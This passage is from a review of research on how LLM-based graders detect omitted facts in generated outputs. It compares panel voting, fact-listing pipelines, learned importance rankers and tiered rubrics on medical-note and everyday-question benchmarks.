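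Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, show that human grades can be a weak standard outside medicine. They collected 5,003 human judgements of individual criteria from seven public benchmarks, including essays, chatbot dialogues and chemistry answers. In six sets with several raters, the weighted kappa between each rater and the average of the others ranged from 0.29 to 0.52. On four of these sets, the automated graders agreed with the human average better than individual raters agreed with the average of the others, although the average used for the automated graders included one more rating and was therefore a little steadier.

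In another set, a rule that gave every answer the same rating for each criterion matched the human label 60% of the time and beat all three language-model graders. In a set of answers to everyday questions, predicting the label only from whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer was 68.1% accurate, and no grader did significantly better. Agreement with human labels may therefore be a poor measure of how carefully a grader reads.

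Deliberately removing a fact from an output avoids part of this problem, but people still have to decide whether the missing fact mattered. Reporting how often several clinicians independently name the same omission would at least separate clear cases from disputed ones.

### Automated graders often make the same mistakes

If graders made unrelated mistakes, a panel could correct its members' errors. The table shows what would happen with three graders that each catch 40% of omissions and wrongly flag 10% of complete answers.

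| How the panel decides | Unrelated mistakes: detection | Unrelated mistakes: false alarms | Identical mistakes: detection | Identical mistakes: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two must flag the answer | 35% | 3% | 40% | 10% |
| Any one can flag it | 78% | 27% | 40% | 10% |

If three graders make unrelated mistakes, a majority vote removes most false alarms but catches slightly fewer omissions than a single grader, because each grader misses more than half. Letting any grader flag an answer catches nearly twice as many. If the graders make identical mistakes, the panel does no better than one grader under either rule and costs three times as much.

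Rao and Callison-Burch's results suggest that real panels are uncomfortably close to the second case. They compared three inexpensive language models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer without an explanation. One might expect such different designs to make different errors.

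Automated graders tended to make the same mistakes as one another. When Jev was confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. The automated graders also agreed with one another more than with the human labels on every set that used graded levels. For ratings of assistant replies, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between graders in the group that included Jev and 0.31 between those graders and people.

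Some of these shared errors may occur because the automated graders apply the scale in the same way. Jev and all three language models rated work lower than people did on six of the seven sets with graded levels, which could happen if the human raters followed conventions that weren't in the written rubric. A panel of automated graders can't correct for a convention if none of them has information about it.

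More expensive graders didn't solve the problem. A common way to save money is to let a cheap grader decide the easy cases and pass uncertain ones to a better model. With Jev as the cheap grader and the three inexpensive models as the fallback, this improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single grader, even when the researchers chose the cut-off with hindsight. With the companies' higher-priced models as the fallback, the largest gain was 1.7 points.

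This seems to conflict with the RuVerBench results, where the errors of two leading models overlapped by only 16.1% on research reports. But that overlap could still be several times what chance would produce, because two graders that each misjudged 6% of criteria independently would share only about 3% of their combined errors. The tests also differ in that RuVerBench graders judge whether an output meets a specific criterion, while graders in most of Rao and Callison-Burch's sets rate quality. Rao and Callison-Burch's highest figures also cover only the errors the decision models were most confident about.

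Neither study measures how often graders miss the same omissions. DeLucia and colleagues come closest, but their evidence is mixed. Different models' completeness scores for the same answer had only low to moderate correlations, except when the models applied the physicians' ready-made criteria, where the correlations rose to between 0.68 and 0.77. Low correlations don't show that a panel of models would catch more omissions, because the models can disagree about everything else in an answer and still all fail to check for the warning about dropped weights.

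Adding a person to a panel of automated graders may help more than adding another model. In nearly a third of the cases where a clinician and an automated grader both called an answer incomplete, they identified entirely different omissions. If both sets of omissions were real, the two graders together found more than either did alone. But someone would have to check that the automated grader's extra findings mattered, since many of its false alarms were about missing content that clinicians considered inessential.

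## Which grading designs recover missed omissions, and at what cost?

Automated graders recognise a missing item much more reliably when a criterion names it. One remedy is to have a model write the criteria by listing the facts in the source before any model is given the output. On OmissionBench, the two best designs of this kind still missed most of the planted omissions, catching about a quarter and just over a third, with few false alarms. Rewording prompts and adding votes did not work nearly as well.

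### How enumerate-then-check works

People made such lists by hand long before language models could. In 2003, assessors at TREC, a series of US government evaluations of search technology, listed the "nuggets" of information that a good answer should contain and marked each as vital or optional. Only the vital nuggets counted towards recall. The pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau introduced in 2004, has several people summarise the same text and weights each fact by the number of summaries that include it. If four people summarised a page about bleach and all four included the warning about mixing it with other cleaners, the warning would get a weight of 4, while a tip that only one person included would get 1.

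As Lin, Welch and colleagues explain in *OmitEHR* (2026), MED-OMIT (2023) uses language models to extract facts from a medical conversation and identify those that a generated note leaves out, then weights each by its effect on a simulated diagnosis.

Fox and colleagues built a grader on the same principle, which they call a pipeline because it works in stages:

1. A model reads the transcript and lists the facts that matter clinically, with a quote to support each.
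2. A second model drops unsupported facts, duplicates and anything a note wouldn't normally record. It grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A third model reads the note and runs a closed check on each fact, marking it as fully present, partly present or absent.
4. If the third model marked any facts absent, the second model looks for them again. It can overturn a verdict only by quoting the words in the note that state the fact.
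5. The software flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

The first two stages never receive the note, because a model given the note might list only the facts it covers. The software compares each prompt with passages from the notes and stops if it finds a match. The third model doesn't receive the severity grades, which might affect how thoroughly it searches. In the test on the 47 reserved consultations, the first stage listed an average of 39.2 facts and the second kept 37.6.

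A fact's severity grade is critical if a competent doctor might act differently without the fact, or if losing it would remove a safety net or create a hidden risk. The grade is supporting if losing the fact would only weaken the record, and peripheral otherwise. A grader who can't decide between two grades takes the lower one.

If the CDC's page on bleach were the source for the bleach answer, the mixing warning would be critical, because a user who didn't see it might breathe toxic vapour. The advice to wash one's hands afterwards would probably be supporting. The grader would flag an answer that left out the warning, but not one that left out only the handwashing advice.

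### Why an average hides the missing fact

Averaging the closed checks' verdicts, about 38 per note, into a coverage score does not reliably distinguish notes with a planted omission from clean ones. One missing fact lowers the average by only about 0.026, and scores for clean notes vary too much for a difference that small to stand out. Average coverage was 0.953 for clean notes and 0.929 for notes with a planted omission.

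On the reserved pairs, a cut-off on the coverage score caught 7.6% of omissions with 2.1% false alarms. Applied to the same verdicts, a severity rule that flagged any absent critical fact caught 20.6% with the same false-alarm rate. On the full benchmark, the severity rule caught 24.6% of omissions, including 39.7% of the critical ones, with 2.7% false alarms.

Fox and colleagues thought of the rule after seeing the verdicts on the reserved pairs, so it could have fit those pairs by luck. This seems unlikely, because the rule caught 27.8% of the omissions in the rest of the benchmark.

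The low false-alarm rate depends on which facts count as "critical". When the researchers let missing supporting facts trigger a flag too, detection rose to 59.0%, but the grader also flagged 35.7% of clean notes, because good notes often leave out supporting facts.

The line for "critical" may also be too generous. A physician on the research team graded ten facts that had triggered the rule, without seeing the pipeline's grades, and called only one critical. After reading the pipeline's reasons, the physician called six critical and the other four supporting. The reasons included context that a quick reading had missed, but their persuasiveness alone could also have swayed the physician. A flag therefore usually identifies something a doctor would want in the note, even if "critical" is often one grade too high.

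### A cheaper design that uses one prompt

The second design is the prompt that won the earlier GEPA search. It tells the grader to make a mental inventory of the important facts in the transcript, check whether the note contains them, and then check the note's statements against the transcript. The model that rewrote the prompts during the search added the inventory, which was in none of the starting prompts.

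The grader ran with reasoning off during the search, so it had little room to follow this instruction. When Fox and colleagues later let it reason, it gave 10 out of 10 to 45 or 46 of the 47 reserved clean notes in each of three runs. They could therefore use a simple rule and flag any note that scored below 10.

The table compares the two designs on the full benchmark. The row on 1,000 notes assumes that 150 of them have an omission.

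| | Pipeline with severity rule | Optimised prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Critical omissions flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Correct flags in 1,000 notes | 37 of 60 | 55 of 108 |
| Price | $0.45 per note | $0.046 per call |
| What a flag tells the reviewer | The missing fact, its severity and a quote from the transcript | The score is below 10 |

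The prompt caught 36.9% of omissions by majority verdict over three runs, which would cost about $0.14 a note, and this is the price to compare with the pipeline's. Single runs cost $0.046 a note and caught 38.6% to 41.0% of omissions, but their false-alarm rates were 6.2% to 9.8%.

The pipeline also costs less per note when several notes share a transcript, because the first two stages run only once. With about four notes per consultation, it costs $0.14 a note. The severity audit accounts for 71% of the full price, so grading severity during the first stage could save a lot, though nobody has tested that. The second look for absent facts could probably be removed, since it overturned 79 of 299 verdicts but made no measurable difference to which notes the pipeline could distinguish.

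Reviewers' time may matter more than either price. A reviewer can check the flag "no record of the clindamycin allergy" in seconds, but to check a score of 9, they have to reread the note against the transcript. The optimised prompt asks the model to list what is missing, but the researchers treat its flag as only a score.

Neither design can easily be adjusted to perform like the other. Most of the prompt's detections are notes that scored exactly 9, so lowering its cut-off by one point reduces detection to 14.3%. The designs also catch partly different notes. At least one flagged a flawed note in 84 of the 112 consultations, compared with 77 for the prompt alone, but the researchers haven't tested the combination as a grader.

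Fox and colleagues treat the two designs as independent evidence that listing and checking is what works. This is less certain for the prompt. A plain prompt that asked for a single completeness score had the same paired discrimination once the model could reason, and nobody tested whether it would also give clean notes a 10. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, a plain prompt gave clean notes a 10 often enough to be usable.

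The pipeline's advantage over a plain grader is also smaller with a better model. When Gemini ran the closed checks, the severity rule caught 22.1% of omissions in the reserved notes, compared with 16.5% for a plain Gemini grader at the same false-alarm rate.

### Does the list help, or the closed checks?

A pipeline of this kind gives the grader a list of facts and requires a verdict on each one. To separate the effects of these two changes, Fox and colleagues put the pipeline's list into an ordinary grader's prompt but still asked for one overall score. The table shows paired discrimination on omissions in the reserved pairs.

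| Design | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.570 |
| One overall score, with the list | 0.634 |
| One overall score, with the list and high reasoning | 0.699 |
| A closed check on each fact | 0.786 |

The list accounts for 0.064 of the 0.216 total gain from the first row to the last, or about 30%, and the closed checks account for the rest.

One reason may be that the grader with the list gave only four different scores across 198 notes, so a note with one missing fact could easily get the same score as the matching note with nothing missing. With closed checks, the share of facts present can fall when just one fact in a list of 39 is missing.

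The split is approximate because the researchers ran the grader with the list only once, and three runs without it ranged from 0.508 to 0.603. The lists also differed slightly because the design in the last row used a simpler version of the pipeline that skips the severity audit.

That simpler version costs $0.094 a note and had slightly better paired discrimination than the full pipeline (0.786 against 0.762). But without severity grades it can't use the severity rule, and the best cut-off on its coverage score caught only 16.0% of omissions, with 8.5% false alarms. The audit is therefore worth its cost for deciding which notes to flag, but not for telling paired notes apart.

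Checking more facts doesn't always make a grader better. The researchers also tested a cruder grader that checked about 62 unaudited facts per consultation. Its coverage score had a paired discrimination of 0.801 on the reserved pairs, within the range of the simpler pipeline's three runs. But the grader flagged every note that didn't fully cover the list, including 98.7% of clean notes. Overlong checklists have the same problem.

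The pipeline makes all its closed checks on a note in a single call. On RuVerBench, graders of coding work became less accurate when they checked several criteria at once, so separate calls might catch more omissions, though they would cost more. OmissionBench doesn't test separate calls.

### Does the benchmark favour the pipeline?

The pipeline lists the facts in a transcript and looks for one that is missing. The researchers built OmissionBench in much the same way, and they built its fact sheets with the same model that the pipeline uses to list facts. The pipeline could therefore do well because it repeats the steps used to build the benchmark.

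Fox and colleagues reply that the cruder grader with 62 facts told the pairs apart about as well, even though it used different prompts and a different model made its lists. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on matching prompts or models. They also point out that the extraction method recovered nearly all the facts that human authors had listed for their own consultations. Their third reply is that DeLucia and colleagues also found ordinary graders weak. This supports Fox and colleagues' account of the problem but not their solution, since that study didn't test this kind of pipeline.

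They also asked a physician to settle disagreements. They selected ten notes, from different consultations, out of 35 on which the pipeline had disagreed with the best ordinary grader or raised a false alarm. The physician didn't know which grader had given which verdict or whether anyone had edited the note, and could decline to answer. The physician agreed with the pipeline on all ten.

This is weaker evidence than the score suggests. The physician co-authored the study and helped design what was tested. With ten cases, the 95% confidence interval for the pipeline's share runs from 72% to 100%. In two of the cases, the ordinary grader may have flagged the note for a different fault, and excluding them gives a fairer score of 8 to 0.

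The physician's task also suited the pipeline because, as in a closed check, it was to say whether a particular fact was in the note. In six cases the researchers had removed that fact themselves. The exercise confirms that the pipeline reads notes correctly and that the ordinary grader missed real gaps, including an omitted drug allergy, but it doesn't show that doctors would choose the same facts for the list.

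In one case, the pipeline flagged a supposedly clean note for omitting the patient's age, 74. The physician agreed that the age was missing but didn't consider it critical.

### Invented and restated facts

A grader that scores a note only by how much of a list it covers does not penalise invented facts. The pipeline's coverage score had a paired discrimination of 0.661 on commissions, compared with 0.939 for the best ordinary grader. On ten pairs where the flawed note contained an invented fact, it was 0.300, so the pipeline tended to score the flawed note higher. Ten pairs are too few to measure the effect well, but a pipeline like this still needs a separate grader for false statements. The optimised prompt checks for both omissions and commissions, and its paired discrimination on commissions was 0.978.

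Both designs failed on notes that contained a restated fact. The severity rule flagged none of the 57 such notes, and the optimised prompt flagged four (7.0%), about the same as its false-alarm rate on clean notes.

Whether a restated fact counts as omitted is partly a design choice. In the simpler pipeline, the closed check is instructed to count a fact as present wherever it appears in the note. In 55 of the benchmark's 61 restated cases, the surviving statement was under a different heading from the one removed. Fox and colleagues suggest scoring each section separately, but haven't tested this. If readers rely on one section alone, a developer could also name that section in the check, for example by asking whether the allergy section records the penicillin allergy.

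### What happened on real notes

Fox and colleagues then ran both designs on the 261 notes from commercial AI scribes, using the rules they had set on the benchmark.

| | Notes with a verified omission flagged | Notes with no verified error flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline with severity rule | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Optimised prompt, below 10 | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Detection roughly doubled, but false alarms rose seven- or eightfold. The pipeline found an average of 2.0 facts missing from each real note, where gaps occur in many places, compared with 1.1 from each benchmark note, which has one planted gap. With the optimised prompt, only 55.8% of the notes without a verified error scored 10, so the rule that worked on the benchmark no longer separated good notes from bad ones.

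Some of these false alarms may be real omissions, because the audit that cleared the notes used a strict definition of error. The actual false-alarm rates are probably lower than the table shows, but nobody knows by how much.

With a new cut-off for the real notes, the optimised prompt caught 32.2% of those with an omission and wrongly flagged 5.2% of the others. The best ordinary grader, at its original cut-off, caught 29.9% and wrongly flagged 9.8%. This modest advantage could shrink on new notes if the researchers chose and tested the cut-off on the same ones. They haven't reset the pipeline's threshold for a critical fact, so they haven't shown a setting that keeps its false alarms below 10% on real notes.

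The pipeline's explanations were more accurate. It flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a verified omission, and for 34 of those, its explanation identified the same missing fact as the audit. The researchers matched facts by shared words, so that count is approximate. It is still useful evidence against the charge of circularity, because nobody had planted these omissions.

### Learning what matters from doctors' summaries

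Fox and colleagues' pipeline uses a model to select the facts that matter, while OmitEHR learns which facts matter from what doctors have chosen to write. OmitEHR checks AI-written summaries of hospital stays. The source for each summary is the patient's complete set of notes, which is often hundreds of sentences long.

Lin and colleagues collected 5,000 admissions as training data, all with summaries written by doctors. A language model labelled each of the 2.9 million sentences in the notes by whether the doctor's summary reflected it. A smaller model then learned to predict those labels. For a new patient, the smaller model ranks every sentence, and a language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers the top 100. Any of these that the summary doesn't cover are candidate omissions.

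Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 summaries, without knowing which system had produced them. The comparison system differed only in using a language model, GPT-5-mini, to rate each sentence's importance.

| Of 250 candidates | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini rates importance |
|---|---|---|
| Both clinicians confirmed | 71 | 17 |
| At least one confirmed | 141 | 83 |

OmitEHR flagged at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed in 24 of the 25 summaries, compared with 12 for the other system. This suggests that doctors' past decisions are a better guide to importance than a general model's assessment, at least for these summaries. The clinicians' standards still varied, since both accepted only half of the OmitEHR candidates that at least one of them accepted.

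In the version that the clinicians reviewed, a check took about 20 seconds and cost $0.13. Using a cheaper model for the coverage check lowers the cost to $0.03, but the clinicians didn't review its results. The cost doesn't rise with the length of the record, because the language model checks at most 100 sentences.

The review measured how many candidates were real omissions, not how many omissions OmitEHR missed. On average, the top 100 sentences included 52% of the sentences labeled relevant. Hospital notes often repeat themselves, so the share of distinct facts could be higher, but OmitEHR can't report anything below the cut-off. The researchers also didn't mix in candidates that the summary already covered, which would have shown how readily the clinicians said yes.

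Because the model learns from doctors' habits, if doctors rarely mention something important in their summaries, the model will rank it low and OmitEHR will fail to detect when it is omitted. The training data came from one hospital, and doctors at another might have different habits.

### When there is no source document

The bleach question has no transcript, so the list of what an answer should contain has to come from experts, guidelines or research.

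Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, describe how they made rubrics for GAMUT, a set of 1,813 everyday questions about photographs. A model searched the web, drafted a rubric, checked its sources, and then researched the question again from scratch instead of only editing its draft. A small trained team then revised the result twice. A general pool of annotators had been unable to improve on the model's drafts.

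GAMUT's rubrics have two levels. In the first, the rubric writer specifies which facts are all required, which belong to a pool where only a few are needed, and which must come in order. Fixed rules then turn this description into the second level, which consists of simple checks for the grader. For example, a pool of seven suitable dishes becomes one check for naming at least two and a less important check for each dish. This lets the writer allow for alternatives without leaving the grader to judge how many are enough.

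Each check also belongs to one of three tiers, called Answer-Critical, Valuable and Context. The score for a tier is:

tier score = (met + 0.5 × partly met − 2 × contradicted) ÷ (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted)

The total score is a weighted sum of the tier scores, with a weight of 0.6 for the critical tier and 0.3 and 0.1 for the other two. Suppose a bleach rubric has three critical checks, for dilution, contact time and the mixing warning. An answer that omits the warning but meets every other check gets 2/3 in the critical tier and 0.80 in total. An answer that instead says mixing is safe gets 0 in the critical tier and 0.40 in total.

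The tiers stop minor points from hiding the missing warning, but averaging means other critical points can still hide it, as in the medical notes. With six critical checks, about the average in GAMUT, the answer that omits the warning would score 0.90. Since the grader has already marked each critical check as met or missing, software could also flag any answer that misses one, with almost no extra computation.

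Most failures on GAMUT were omissions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, left out the content of 29.2% of checks and contradicted 4.1%. Its score rose by 15 points when the question named the object in the photograph, so some of the omissions occurred because it didn't recognise the object. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 gave very similar scores when they graded the same answers, though this doesn't show that the rubrics are complete.

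More direct evidence on completeness comes from medicine. Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026) had models search trusted medical websites and write rubrics for 254 HealthBench conversations. They then measured how many of the physicians' requirements each rubric covered (*Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*).

| Source of the rubric | Physicians' requirements covered |
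|---|---|
| The same general criteria for every question | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, from the question alone | 40.8% |
| Models with retrieved medical evidence | 50.2% |

Retrieval helped, but the lists still lacked half of what the physicians asked for, which limits how many omissions a grader can catch. If a list covers half of the important items and a grader recognises 90% of the listed items that an answer lacks, the grader will catch about 45% of important omissions.

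The retrieval-based rubrics also contained many extra items, with only 29% of their requirements matching anything the physicians had asked for. Some of the others may be sensible points that the physicians overlooked, but a grader that flagged every missing item would raise many false alarms.

The hard part of writing these medical rubrics seems to be inferring what a particular user needs, which may matter more than adding medical facts. When the researchers removed the step that works out what the user's situation calls for, coverage fell by 14.6 percentage points, compared with only 0.4 points when they removed the step that splits the evidence into separate facts. Similarly, someone writing a rubric for a walking tour for elderly visitors has to infer that the visitors need rest breaks.

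The researchers also tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one had a single harmful change, such as a missing warning sign or unjustified reassurance. The better answer scored higher in 38.2% of pairs, and the rest were ties. Paired discrimination was 0.69, compared with 0.58 for a grader without a rubric. The researchers didn't report omissions separately, so these figures don't show how much the rubrics helped with missing content alone.

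Paying experts to write the list is probably worthwhile for questions that many people ask. A list for the bleach question costs the same whether it is used to grade one answer or ten thousand, and the experts only have to mark the mixing warning as critical once. For less common questions, a guideline could replace the transcript, and a model could extract and grade its contents.

However, guidelines describe typical cases. A list based on a guideline for stopping alprazolam might not cover the IatroBench patient, who couldn't find a doctor willing to supervise the dose reduction.
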